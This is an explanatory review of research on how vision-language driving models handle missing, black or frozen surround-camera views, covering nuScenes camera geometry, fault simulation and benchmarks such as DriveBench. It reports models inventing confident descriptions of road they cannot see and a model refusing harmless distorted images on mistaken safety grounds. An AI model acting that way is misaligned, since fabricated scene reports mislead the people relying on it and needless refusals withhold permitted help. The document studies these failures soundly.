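# Missing and frozen camera views in vision-language models for driving

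## Surround cameras, how they fail, and the models that read them

A self-driving car usually captures the road with a surround-view rig, a set of cameras that together cover the full circle around it. In recent years researchers have connected these rigs to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, and to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a VLM and output a path for the car to drive. A camera can go dark, freeze on an old image or lose frames. Researchers imitate these faults by withholding or corrupting some of the images, then check whether the model mentions the gap, whether it draws sound conclusions from the cameras that still work, and whether it describes road it has no image of or plans a path through it.

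### The nuScenes rig

Many of these tests use recordings from the *nuScenes* dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen from about 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore for their dense traffic, rare objects and awkward manoeuvres. The two recording cars each carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Tests of language models mostly use the camera images alone, so the other sensors cannot make up for a lost view.

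The camera files are named CAM_FRONT, CAM_FRONT_LEFT, CAM_FRONT_RIGHT, CAM_BACK_LEFT, CAM_BACK_RIGHT and CAM_BACK. Five of the cameras have a 70° field of view and point 55° apart, so neighbours overlap by 15°. The rear camera has a 110° field of view and overlaps each neighbour by 20°. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) list the same six overlaps in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* and point out that cameras further apart do not overlap, so an object in the front-right image cannot be in the back-left image at the same moment.

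The six fields add up to 460°, so 100° of the circle has double cover and the other 260° depends on a single camera.

| Camera | Direction, from straight ahead | Field of view | Part that no other camera covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | 0° | 70° | 40° |
| Front-left, front-right | 55° to either side | 70° | 40° each |
| Back-left, back-right | 110° to either side | 70° | 35° each |
| Back | 180° | 110° | 70° |

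These nominal angles probably make the rig look more redundant than it is. *VGD* (2025), a paper on reconstructing street scenes in 3D, puts the overlap between nuScenes cameras at about 10%. *DETR3D* (2021), which presents an object detector that processes all six images together, reports that 18,147 objects in the validation recordings, 9.7% of the total, had a centre visible to more than one camera. Objects in the overlap strips are also more likely to be cut off at the edge of the picture, so even the second view is often poor.

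Each camera took 12 images a second, but annotators labelled only two moments per second, called keyframes, by putting a 3D box around each vehicle, pedestrian or other object of interest. The dataset also includes the images in between, without these hand-made labels. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that the keyframe rate is lower because the lidar made 20 scans a second, and the team sampled moments when the scans and camera images lined up well.

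The difference between keyframes and recorded frames is easy to miss, but it determines how old the repeated image is in a test of stale images. Repeating the previous keyframe gives the model an image half a second old, while repeating the previous recorded frame gives it one about 83 milliseconds old. At 10 metres per second, the car moves five metres in the first interval and less than one metre in the second.

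### What a lost view takes away

Suppose a car is about to move into the lane on its left, and a cyclist is riding in that lane roughly level with the car's rear door. The cyclist is about 110° to the left of straight ahead. The front-left camera covers only up to 90°, and the rear camera's view begins at 125°. These limits shift slightly for objects close to the car because the cameras are mounted at different points. Only the back-left camera captures the cyclist. Without it, the other five images can look exactly as they would if the lane were empty.

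No amount of reasoning over those five images at that instant will recover the cyclist. This is why the loss of a view differs from ordinary image noise, where the evidence is still there in a worse form. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, also use the lane change as an example of a decision that the front camera cannot support, since it depends on traffic beside and behind the car. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is for present purposes the same thing as a VLM.)

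Other images sometimes contain part of the missing information. A bus in the same place might extend into the front-left image. A wall or lane marking that leaves the image on one side of the gap and reappears in the image on the other side probably runs through it. If the model receives video, a rear-camera image from a few seconds earlier may show the cyclist approaching on the left. Small, fast objects near the car are the worst case, because they fit inside the uncovered wedge and their positions in older images are soon out of date.

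### How cameras fail

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, worked out how each part of a vehicle camera could fail and what picture would result. Dirt, rain or ice on the lens alters the image, and a thick enough layer of ice blocks it. Water in the housing or an electrical overload can stop the images. A broken shutter can leave them entirely black. The image signal processor is the chip that turns raw sensor readings into a picture. If it fails, the camera transmits nothing, and if it gets stuck while correcting the distortion of a wide-angle lens, the image may freeze.

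Ceccarelli and Secci could not credibly rate the risk of any individual fault because the reference data did not exist. Without such data, an average over simulated faults shows how a model behaves under them but very little about how often they would occur on the road.

Some failures start outside the camera. *M2-Occ* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists communication dropouts alongside blocked lenses and broken hardware. It also notes that most methods for mapping the space around a car from its cameras assume every view is available. A frame can also arrive late because the software handling it has fallen behind.

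Recalls of parking cameras show that these faults reach cars on sale. NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, published a recall of 1,075,299 Ford and Lincoln vehicles over a software error that may delay the rear camera image, freeze it or keep it off the screen. In a further recall of 200,061 vehicles, NHTSA (2025) describes an image that is blank or stays on the display after the driver has finished reversing. Automotive Dive reports that Ford recalled about 160,000 vehicles because of a loose circuit board connector. All of these images were shown to a human driver, who can look over a shoulder, so the recalls don't show how a driving model responds to the same faults.

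By the time a fault reaches the model it has one of four forms:

- The image is absent, and the model gets five pictures where it should get six.
- The image is there but black.
- The image is frozen: the computer receives an old picture again as if it were current.
- Frames drop out intermittently, so that the view comes and goes.

A program outside the model can easily catch some of these failures. Ceccarelli and Secci note that an entirely black image is easy to detect, though the lost picture is hard to recover. A frozen frame is harder to detect because it shows a plausible street. The program has to compare it with the previous frame, the other cameras, or the car's speed. Even then, a working camera may produce nearly identical frames while the car waits at a red light. CBS News' *Ford recalls more than 1 million vehicles over rearview camera glitch* quotes the regulator's concern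 that frozen images can give a false idea of where the vehicle is relative to its surroundings.

In one prominent case, the images did go to software that drives. NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, over an alleged failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 2.4 million cars with the system. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that, in the crashes they had reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The investigation concerns degraded images rather than missing ones, but the problem is similar in that the system carried on after its input got worse.

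### From six images to an answer or a path

A typical VLM cuts a picture into small squares. An image encoder, a neural network trained on large numbers of pictures, turns the squares into lists of numbers. A further layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the image tokens and the text tokens of the question as one sequence. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

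Each additional camera lengthens the row of tokens. If one token stands for a square of 28 by 28 pixels, a full-size nuScenes image of 1600 by 900 pixels comes to about 1,800 tokens and six images to about 11,000. Developers often shrink the images to save computation. They usually put a short text label such as "back left" before each camera's tokens so that the model can tell the views apart. The alternative is to tile the views into a single picture. Liu and colleagues combine six synchronised videos into one, arranged in a grid of two rows and three columns, and give that to the model.

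No step in this procedure checks that each group of tokens comes from a working camera. A missing image makes the row of tokens shorter, a black image produces tokens that encode blackness, and a frozen image produces ordinary tokens. In each case the language model will still produce a fluent sentence. It may have learned in training to mention a missing image, but whether it does has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the design.

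A VLA works the same way up to the last stage, where it outputs a path, normally a short series of positions that the car should reach at fixed times. Some VLAs write the coordinates as text. Others use special tokens that each stand for a small movement, or pass the language model's internal activations to a separate network that produces the path. Many also take in the car's current speed, its recent motion and a route instruction such as "turn left". These extra inputs help with driving but make testing harder, because the model can produce a reasonable path from them even when the images are useless.

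### What the tests measure

In driving question answering, a model answers a written question about a recorded scene, and its answer is scored against a reference. Fong and colleagues list several such datasets built on nuScenes, among them nuScenes-QA, which tests understanding of the whole scene, and DriveLM, which connects questions about objects with questions about how to drive around them. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers are simple to score because they either match the reference or don't. For free-form answers, Liu and colleagues use a second language model to give each answer a score between 0 and 1.

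A model may answer a question correctly without using the images. The answer to "Should the car slow down for the pedestrian ahead?" is easy to guess from the wording. Researchers use the term "language prior" for what a model can guess from a question's wording and general knowledge, without the image. Liu and colleagues found three models specialised for driving or robotics that scored above 95 out of 100 on questions about what the car should do next, but averaged only 28 to 34 on questions about how things in the scene were moving. They conclude that the models rely on generic driving knowledge, and it is hard to find another explanation for such a gap. Removing a camera from a model like that might not change its score on questions about what the car should do next.

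In an open-loop test of planning, the model plans from a recording, and its plan has no effect on what comes next in the recording. The score is usually the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver actually reached, along with how often the planned path would have hit something. On nuScenes the plan normally covers three seconds, during which a car mostly keeps doing what it was already doing. Fong and colleagues, who include members of the original nuScenes team, report that, as a result, a planner that used only the car's own past and present motion outperformed methods that had cameras, lidar or maps. So if someone blacks out a camera and the open-loop error barely changes, the planner may have coped with the loss or may never have used that camera.

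In closed-loop tests, the model drives a simulated car. Its steering and braking determine the next images, so small errors can build up into a crash. Fong and colleagues argue that the field should move to this kind of test. However, the images come from a simulator and may differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. Liu and colleagues ran specialist driving models in a simulator named AlpaSim and found that those that answered surround-view questions better also tended to drive better. This correlation might only mean that stronger models are better at both.

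### Three ways to respond to a gap

In the cyclist example, the back-left camera is dead and the model is asked whether the car can move left. The model can report that it has no usable picture from that side. It can also reason from the remaining views, for instance from a cyclist who was in the rear image two seconds ago. If no other camera covers that part of the lane, it should conclude that the question has no safe answer yet. Or it can fill in the missing view and reply that the left lane is clear.

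The boundary between the second and third responses is not sharp. Assuming that a guard rail continues through the gap is a sensible inference, while assuming that a lane is empty because the other lanes are empty is a guess. Both produce equally confident sentences, so the answer alone may not show which one occurred. In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer and to name the camera that held the evidence, and found cases in which the answer was right but the camera was wrong.

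The same model can also respond in more than one of these ways. It may correctly name the back-left camera when asked whether any image is faulty, then describe an empty lane when asked about the lane change with the same six inputs. It can even do both in a single reply, giving a warning about the camera followed by an invented description of the lane.

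## How a missing view is simulated and what reaches the model

In the cyclist example, the back-left camera was dead. To test this kind of failure, researchers have to decide which cameras fail, for how long, and what the model receives in place of the lost image. These decisions affect whether the model can detect the missing view and whether it has other views to reason from.

### Camera Crash and Frame Lost

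The two standard faults come from research on object detectors without a language component. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested 26 detectors that place the objects around a car on a top-down map. They corrupted the nuScenes validation recordings in eight ways, two of which imitate cameras that stop delivering images.

Camera Crash picks a set of cameras at random and drops all their images. The set stays the same from one moment to the next and contains two cameras at the easy level, four at the moderate level and five at the hard level.

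Frame Lost has no fixed set. At every moment it drops each camera's image independently, with probability *p* = *s*/6, where *s* is 2, 4 or 5 for the three levels. With six cameras, the average number of lost images is 6 × *s*/6 = *s*, the same as under Camera Crash. The losses fall differently, though:

| Level | Cameras lost under Camera Crash | Chance of losing each image under Frame Lost | Chance that Frame Lost removes all six at once |
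| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 4 | 2/3 | 8.8% |
| Hard | 5 | 5/6 | 33.5% |

Camera Crash always leaves at least one camera working, while Frame Lost at the hard level leaves none about a third of the time. However, cameras recover under Frame Lost, and their outages last 1/(1 − *p*) frames on average, which is 1.5, 3 or 6 frames depending on the level. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of RoboBEV, reports 866,736 images in the corrupted dataset. Dividing that by eight faults, three levels and six cameras gives 6,019 moments, the number of keyframes in the validation recordings. A "frame" here is therefore a keyframe, and because keyframes are half a second apart, the average outage lasts between 0.75 and 3 seconds.

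Frame Lost was meant to test whether a detector can fall back on the last image from the same camera. Xie and colleagues give an example with BEVFormer, a detector that keeps a memory of earlier moments. It still tried to place objects on the front-left side when that camera lost a frame, but placed none there when the camera crashed. DETR3D, which has no such memory, kept 67.7% of its normal score under Camera Crash and 61.7% under Frame Lost, averaged over the three levels. The moments with no image at all may partly explain the lower figure under Frame Lost.

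*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on both faults. Its benchmark, DriveBench, puts 1,261 questions about 200 nuScenes keyframes to 12 VLMs, with clean images and with 15 kinds of corruption. The supplement defines Camera Crash as replacing the images of the affected cameras with black frames, and Frame Lost as setting some frames to black at random. It doesn't give the number of cameras affected or the probability of losing a frame. The team generated the corruptions with algorithms from earlier work, including RoboBEV, so the levels of two, four and five cameras may have carried over, but this is a guess.

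Most of the difference between the two faults disappears in DriveBench because each question is about a single moment. A camera that has been dead for 20 seconds and one that has just dropped a frame both appear as one black picture. Xie and colleagues added the two previous keyframes for one model, Qwen2-VL 7B, but only with all the images intact or all of them black, since producing 15 corruptions of the older frames would have taken too many resources. DriveBench's Frame Lost scores therefore don't measure whether a VLM can use a camera's last good image.

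### Five ways to represent a gap

**Black pixels.** Software usually subtracts an average brightness from each pixel before an image enters the encoder, so black becomes a set of clearly negative numbers. Setting the pixels to zero after this step produces a medium grey instead. "Zeroed pixels" in a paper can mean either. A uniformly black image is a clue that the view is missing, because even in a tunnel or on an unlit road, the pixels hardly ever all have the same value.

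**Zeroed image features.** The experimenter leaves the image unchanged and sets the encoder's output to zero. The language model receives the usual number of image tokens, but they carry no information about the image. No working camera produces such an input, and a model has probably never been trained on one, so it has little basis for recognising it as a fault.

One comparison suggests that the choice between black pixels and zeroed features matters a great deal. Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent, a model fine-tuned on the DriveLM driving questions. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, it scored 95.6% with clean images, 64.9% with black pixels and 90.7% with zeroed features. On questions about the car's own behaviour, it scored 58.8%, 28.2% and 35.9% respectively.

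The 90.7% comes from the model learning to answer "going ahead", which is correct for most of the motion questions in the original data. The 26-point gap between the black picture and the empty features is more surprising, since neither contains any information about the road. The black picture seems to move the model away from its default answer, while the empty features do not. If so, a researcher could make the loss of a camera look serious or almost harmless just by changing how the missing view is encoded.

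**When an image is omitted**, the message contains one picture fewer, and the only clue is the count or, if the pictures are labelled, a missing label. The count is a weak clue under DriveBench's standard instructions, which allow for "up to six camera images". The instructions also list the cameras in a fixed order: front, front-left, front-right, back, back-left, back-right. If order alone identified the pictures, omitting the rear view would move the back-left picture into fourth place, which the list assigns to the rear. The model could then interpret the picture correctly but place its contents in the wrong position around the car. A text label before each picture prevents this.

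**An omitted image with a written notice.** *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) removes a withheld input from the message and normally from the task description too, so that the prompt never names something the model didn't get. Driving questions are an exception, because the car's cameras are fixed and known in advance. For these, the paper splits the six views into two sets of three and names the withheld cameras in the prompt. This set-up can therefore test whether the model draws the right conclusion once it knows about a gap, but not whether it notices the gap by itself. In a real car, a separate fault detector would have to supply the notice.

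**A repeated old frame.** Neither RoboBEV nor DriveBench includes a frozen camera among its faults. One would be easy to simulate by resending the camera's last image in place of each new one from some moment on. The repeated image looks normal, so the fault can be detected only from information outside it. The other views keep changing, the speed reading shows that the car is moving, and the areas where neighbouring cameras' views overlap no longer match. A model that receives only one image and no information about motion has no way to detect the fault.

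### Separate pictures, panoramas and grids

When the model receives each view as a separate labelled picture, a dead camera affects only its own group of tokens, and the label still identifies the direction of the missing view. Developers can also stitch the views side by side into one wide picture, where a dead camera appears as a black band between two live views.

The grid video that Liu and colleagues use has the front-left, front and front-right views in the top row and the left-rear, rear and right-rear views in the bottom row. If a camera is missing, something still has to fill its tile, most naturally black for the whole clip. A black tile is a strong clue that a camera is dead because it contrasts with five moving street scenes, and its position shows which camera it is. Liu and colleagues also ran their questions with the front view alone, but they do not specify whether the other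 five tiles went black or the front video filled the whole frame. Five black tiles would suggest five dead cameras, while a full-frame front video would look like an ordinary clip from a car with one camera.

Shrinking the grid to the width of a single nuScenes image (1,600 pixels) reduces the detail in each view, leaving about 200 tokens per view, compared with about 1,800 at full size.

Another, less obvious problem is that touching edges match in the top row of the grid but not in the bottom row. In the top row, the right edge of the front-left picture and the left edge of the front picture show roughly the same strip of road. In the bottom row, the rear camera faces backwards, so the right edge of its picture shows what is on the car's left. That edge touches the right-rear tile, but the matching strip in the left-rear picture is at the far left of the grid, two tiles away.

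If the rear tile is black and a model fills it by continuing the kerbs and lane markings from the tiles on either side, it would extend the wrong part of the scene. The edges that touch the rear tile in the bottom row show road beside the car and towards the front. The same method would be reasonable in the top row. Filling the rear tile correctly requires knowing which way each camera points, which the grid doesn't show.

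### How many views a DriveBench question comes with

DriveBench uses recordings from a six-camera car, but for many questions the model receives only one camera's view. On those questions, a model under Camera Crash doesn't see black pictures alongside good ones. Xie and colleagues mention this when describing how they showed the pictures to human participants, who, like the models, received only a single view when a question concerned only one camera.

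The 200 multiple-choice perception questions are of this kind, since each asks how one tagged object is moving. Other questions concern the whole scene, such as "What are the important objects in the current scene?", and come with several views. In one example under Frame Lost, GPT-4o listed trucks in the front, front-left, front-right and back-right pictures. Planning questions are mixed, with some asking about a collision with one particular object and others about safe actions in general. DriveBench also asks models how many cameras have failed, which would make little sense with one picture. Liu and colleagues classify DriveBench as not multi-view, which is a bit too strong but right for the questions about single objects.

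For those questions, Camera Crash can't produce a partial loss. If the fault hits the camera in the question, the model gets one black image, which is the same input as in DriveBench's no-image condition, since that also consists of black images. If the fault hits another camera, the model gets one intact image. Neither case tests whether a model can reason from the views that remain.

This makes the scores hard to interpret unless one knows how often each case occurred. If the fault hit the relevant camera in a share *q* of the questions, the expected accuracy is

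accuracy under Camera Crash = *q* × accuracy with black images + (1 − *q*) × accuracy with clean images.

In principle, one could solve this for *q*. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 59.0% with clean images, 56.5% with all-black images and 58.0% under Camera Crash, which gives a *q* of 0.4. But it scored 56.0% under Frame Lost, lower than with all-black images, so the same calculation gives an impossible 1.2. With 200 questions, half a percentage point is a single answer, so these differences are too small to estimate *q* reliably.

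### One question under each representation

One DriveBench question asks for the moving status of an object tagged c1, CAM_BACK, 0.6958, 0.6241. The options are turning left, going ahead and turning right. The tag lists the object's identifier, the camera, and the object's position as fractions of the image's width and height, measured from the top left corner. In a full-size nuScenes image, that position is 1,113 pixels across and 562 down, right of the centre and a little below it.

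Given the rear camera's nominal 110° field of view, the object lies about 29° to the right of the picture's centre. The right side of a rear picture shows the car's left, so the object is behind the car on its left, about 151° from straight ahead. The back-left camera's view ends at 145°, so only the rear camera covers the object's centre, though part of the object might extend into the back-left picture if it is close.

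If the rear camera fails, the model gets one of the following along with the question:

| Representation | Only the rear view is sent | All six views are due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black pixels | One black picture | Five street scenes and a black picture labelled CAM_BACK |
| Zeroed features | A block of empty image tokens | Five street scenes and an empty block labelled CAM_BACK |
| Omitted image | Text alone | Five street scenes, none labelled CAM_BACK |
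| Omitted image with notice | Text alone, with a line naming CAM_BACK as withheld | Five street scenes and the same line |
| Old frame | One ordinary street scene, out of date | Six street scenes, one of them out of date |

In the first four rows, the object's movement can't be determined. None of the three options allows for that answer, so a model that follows the format has to guess.

By contrast, an old frame would lead to the right answer if the vehicle had already begun to turn when the camera froze, and the model would get credit for describing a past scene. If the vehicle has moved since, the coordinates may now point to empty road or a different vehicle. This mismatch is a possible clue that the frame is old, but a model could just as easily describe whatever is at that spot.

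The question includes the tag in all ten cells of the table. Even without an image, the model can infer from the question that there is an object behind the car, roughly where it is, and that it can turn. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL 7B's answers to fully black images varied with the camera and coordinates in the question, and concluded that models can guess from these cues.

In a second version of the perception questions, Xie and colleagues tried to remove the cue by drawing a red box around the object and asking about "the object inside red bounding box", with no coordinates in the text. With black images, Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy was then 50.0%, because it always answered "going ahead", which is correct for half the questions. With the coordinates, its accuracy was 56.5%. The difference is 13 questions out of 200 for one model, so the evidence is modest, but it is in the expected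 direction.

A guess based on position can also go wrong. Asked about this object with the rear picture intact, GPT-4o said that a red car was turning right, but it was turning left. Xie and colleagues attribute the error to the model's reliance on the car's position on the right of the frame. A model could make the same guess from the number 0.6958 alone, so it could give this wrong answer with or without the picture.

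The tags also make the test easier than a real camera failure in one respect. They exist because the rear camera was working when the data was recorded. If a car's rear camera had failed, no one could supply the coordinates of a vehicle that only that camera could see, and the model would first have to consider that something might be there. Questions about the whole scene are closer to a real failure because they don't point to any object in the missing view.

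## Whether models notice a failed camera

Noticing a failed camera can mean mentioning it unasked, identifying it when asked, or changing an answer because of it. A model may do one of these without the others. In early trials for *VisionTrap* (2025), a test built on unanswerable questions about images, models often recognised in their reasoning that a question had no answer but still gave a confident wrong one. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports a similar gap for edited photographs that lack an essential part of an object. A simple classifier using the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, separated the edited photographs from the originals with a score of 0.89 to 0.94 out of 1. Although the activations contained this information, the model's own answers, after reasoning, were right for only 29% of the edited photographs.

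### The construction of DriveBench

DriveBench appears to be the first systematic test of whether driving VLMs can detect camera faults. Its 12 models, including GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The problems with interpreting those scores also apply to any newer model tested on DriveBench.

Xie and colleagues took the benchmark's 200 keyframes from the DriveLM training data. About 78.6% of DriveLM's questions about the car's own next movement have "going ahead" as the answer, so they resampled for a better balance. They also removed questions that depend on earlier frames or on partly hidden objects, and favoured cases that GPT-4o could interpret. Each keyframe has images from six cameras, and each image appears in one clean and 15 corrupted versions, which makes 19,200 images in total.

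The 20,498 question-answer pairs consist of the 1,261 driving questions and another 19,237 that mention a corruption or ask about it. GPT-4 wrote the additional pairs by adding the corruption to the original questions and changing the reference answers where necessary.

People answered the multiple-choice questions for 15 of the keyframes. On questions about how an object was moving, they scored 93.3% with clean images, 80.0% under Camera Crash and 40.0% under Frame Lost. GPT-4o scored 59.0%, 50.0% and 51.5%. Fifteen questions per condition is very few, but a fall from 14 correct answers to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. Since most of the models lost far less accuracy than people did, Xie and colleagues asked whether the models had detected anything wrong with the images.

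### Naming the fault, then asking about it

In the first of two experiments, the team tested how naming the fault in the question changed accuracy on the multiple-choice motion questions. The images had the same kind of corruption whether or not the question named the fault. The table gives the accuracy before the fault was named and the change, in percentage points, after it was named. The last column comes from the second experiment, in which the models had to identify the fault.

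| Model | Camera Crash, unnamed | Change when named | Frame Lost, unnamed | Change when named | Sensor-fault questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | −12.94 | 51.5% | −10.99 | 44.25% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 58.0% | −20.94 | 56.0% | −29.85 | 22.83% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 39.0% | +7.19 | 29.5% | +11.01 | 52.25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0% | −2.79 | 50.0% | −8.97 | 18.83% |
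| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | −1.27 | 50.0% | −0.26 | 24.08% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.0% | −6.13 | 26.5% | −18.29 | 21.83% |
| InternVL2 8B | 50.5% | −17.51 | 31.0% | −0.23 | 29.92% |
| Phi-3 | 32.5% | +3.03 | 23.5% | +8.29 | 16.83% |
| Phi-3.5 | 58.5% | −16.37 | 57.0% | −9.31 | 25.58% |

Most models lost accuracy when the question mentioned the fault. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign of awareness, with the models acknowledging that they can't answer. They found more uncertainty in the replies and quote one that says the object's motion is impossible to determine because of the camera crash. They don't report how many replies were of this kind.

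The near-zero changes for LLaVA-1.5 13B can be explained more simply by the fact that it answers "going ahead" whatever the picture shows. That answer is right for 100 of the 200 original questions. A few questions seem to have been dropped in the rewording, because the published changes for all nine models fit exactly if the reworded set had 197 questions for Camera Crash and 195 for Frame Lost. "Going ahead" would then be right for 96 and 97 of them respectively, which gives changes of −1.27 and −0.26 percentage points without any change in the model's behaviour. This also suggests that GPT-4 changed almost none of the correct answers. If "cannot be determined" had become the correct answer to many of the questions, this model's accuracy would have fallen far more.

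In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the model directly what was wrong with the images. The sensor-fault average combines Camera Crash, Frame Lost and Saturate, which changes colour strength without removing any image. For Camera Crash and Frame Lost, they also wrote questions about how many cameras had failed. An early version of the paper describes this result as covering questions about both the type of fault and the number of failed cameras, while the final version mentions only the type of fault.

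The average scores appear to include the counting questions. If they covered only the three faults, with 200 questions each, GPT-4o's 44.25% would mean 265.5 correct answers out of 600. That isn't a whole number, so the average must include other questions. Xie and colleagues give no separate score for counting, so Qwen2-VL 72B, which scored highest of the 12 models at 52.25%, could recognise nearly every dead camera but be unable to count them, or it could be mediocre at both.

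The two models fine-tuned for driving scored lowest, with 9.00% for DriveLM and 9.42% for Dolphins. These low scores may be due more to trouble following the answer format than to trouble noticing failed cameras. Even with clean images, Dolphins got only 7% of the three-option motion questions right, while guessing would get about 33%.

### Why a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of awareness

Across the nine models, those that recognised sensor faults better tended to lose slightly less accuracy, though nine models are too few to establish a pattern. If losing accuracy were a sign of awareness, they should have lost more. Qwen2-VL 72B had the best recognition score, yet its accuracy rose when the question named the fault. Qwen2-VL 7B lost the most accuracy and recognised fewer than a quarter of the faults.

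Qwen2-VL 72B may have noticed the fault before the question mentioned it. With all-black images and no mention of a fault, it scored 23.5%, less than it would have got by giving the same answer every time, so it probably gave none of the three options on many questions. If some of those replies were refusals, then naming the fault made it guess more often, and its accuracy would rise even though it had already noticed the fault. This is speculative, but it shows that either a rise or a fall in accuracy is compatible with noticing.

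DriveBench's results for milder faults suggest that the wording alone has a large effect. GPT-4o scored 60.5% on over-bright images and 59.0% on clean ones, but its accuracy fell by 8.69 points when the question mentioned the brightness. The fall for Camera Crash was only about four points larger. For Qwen2-VL 7B, mentioning the brightness lowered accuracy by 9.74 points, and the falls for Camera Crash and Frame Lost were about 11 and 20 points larger than that. Wording is a less likely explanation for differences of this size, although "camera crash" also sounds more serious than "brightness".

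Telling a model that its input is missing can also make its guesses worse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 questions from medical and general image benchmarks without the images. The first prompt didn't mention the missing image, while the second stated that it was missing and told the model to guess. The second prompt lowered accuracy in most categories. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, it lowered accuracy in 23 categories, raised it in 5 and made no difference in 2. Because the second prompt told the model to guess, refusals are unlikely to explain much of the difference. Some of the points lost on DriveBench may therefore come from models choosing wrong options rather than refusing to answer.

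Researchers could separate these explanations with a control in which the prompt mentions a camera fault but all the images are clean. If GPT-4o still lost 13 points, the prompt would account for its entire loss under Camera Crash. If it lost only 2, the other 11 would depend on the images. Xie and colleagues don't report this control, and no published driving study appears to include it.

DriveBench's data may contain part of this control. When Camera Crash hits a camera other than the one in a motion question, the question mentions a crash but the picture is intact. Splitting the replies by whether the picture was black would show how often models hedge about an intact picture. This analysis would take little work, since the images and questions already exist.

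*MissingBench-Verified* comes closest to the right design outside driving. It pairs every edited photograph with its original, and the same models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the originals. It also adds a simulated report from a detector that failed to find the part. This report made "not visible" answers more common in all nine models, and its effect was stronger when it came after the model's first answer than before the question. Such reports evidently have a strong influence on the models' answers, which is useful if the reports are true. A driving test would also have to include false reports to find out whether the model checks them against the pictures.

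### How to score a justified refusal

DriveBench's motion questions have no "cannot be determined" option, so a model that gives this answer is marked wrong even when the only relevant camera has failed. GPT-4o's accuracy under Camera Crash fell from 50.0% to 37.1% when the question named the fault. If refusals spread evenly over the questions accounted for the whole drop, GPT-4o declined to answer about a quarter of them.

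DriveBench's other main metric, a score out of 100 from a second language model, GPT-3.5, only partly fixes this. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 gives 50 points for choosing the correct option and up to 15 for an explanation that considers conditions such as weather or sensor limitations. A model that declines to answer because a camera has failed can earn those 15 points but always loses the 50.

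An invented answer can score much higher. In one of DriveBench's examples, Qwen2-VL 72B received only black images and replied that the object appeared to be moving forward. GPT-3.5 gave this answer 75 points, the same as the model's answer with the clean image. The 75 points included 10 of the 15 available for awareness of conditions.

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, ask six open models yes-or-no driving questions, with the real image and with a blank one. They calculate accuracy only from replies they can resolve to yes or no, so a refusal counts neither for nor against a model. A model that declines 90 of 100 questions is scored only on the other 10, which may well be the easiest.

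The third approach counts a refusal as correct when the evidence is missing. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) does this with DriveAnswer, a set of 20,151 questions based on nuScenes. Each question comes in two versions, one with enough camera views and moments to answer it and one without. The model should answer the first and abstain on the second.

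To see how much the choice matters, take 100 multiple-choice questions whose only relevant camera is dead, and suppose that "going ahead" is the right answer for half of them:

| Treatment of refusals | Model that always answers "going ahead" | Model that always declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, as in DriveBench | 50% | 0% |
| Left out, as in Gangisetty and colleagues | 50% | No score |
| Correct if the evidence is missing, as in DriveAnswer | 0% | 100% |

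The 100% in the last row would be just as misleading on its own, since a model that always declines to answer is useless in a car. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report separately how often a model answers without enough evidence and how often it abstains when it has enough. Their main measure gives credit only if the model gets both versions of a question right, so both models in the table would score zero.

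The best model without extra training answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. In just 21.55% of the pairs, a model also abstained on the version without enough evidence and marked the location of everything the answer depended on. Marking every location is hard in itself, so failures to abstain don't explain the whole gap.

A model can also refuse to answer without having noticed a fault. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on questions about distorted images, and treated a refusal on a badly distorted image as good behaviour. But Gemini refused eight times because the image conflicted with its safety settings, although none of the images were explicit. It most likely mistook the distortion for explicit content. A person or another model therefore has to check the reason given in each reply before refusals are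 counted as evidence that a model noticed a fault.

### Reports that nobody asked for

Xie and colleagues conclude that models acknowledge a fault only when the prompt raises it. Their examples mostly support this. GPT-4o's list of objects under Frame Lost, for example, does not mention missing frames, even though some of the pictures were black. However, they do not report how often a model mentioned a fault unasked.

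When asked about safe actions in artificially darkened images, GPT-4o answered that it was getting dark and advised switching on the headlights. It detected the darkness but attributed it to the time of day. A model could explain a black image from a dead camera in the same way, especially at night.

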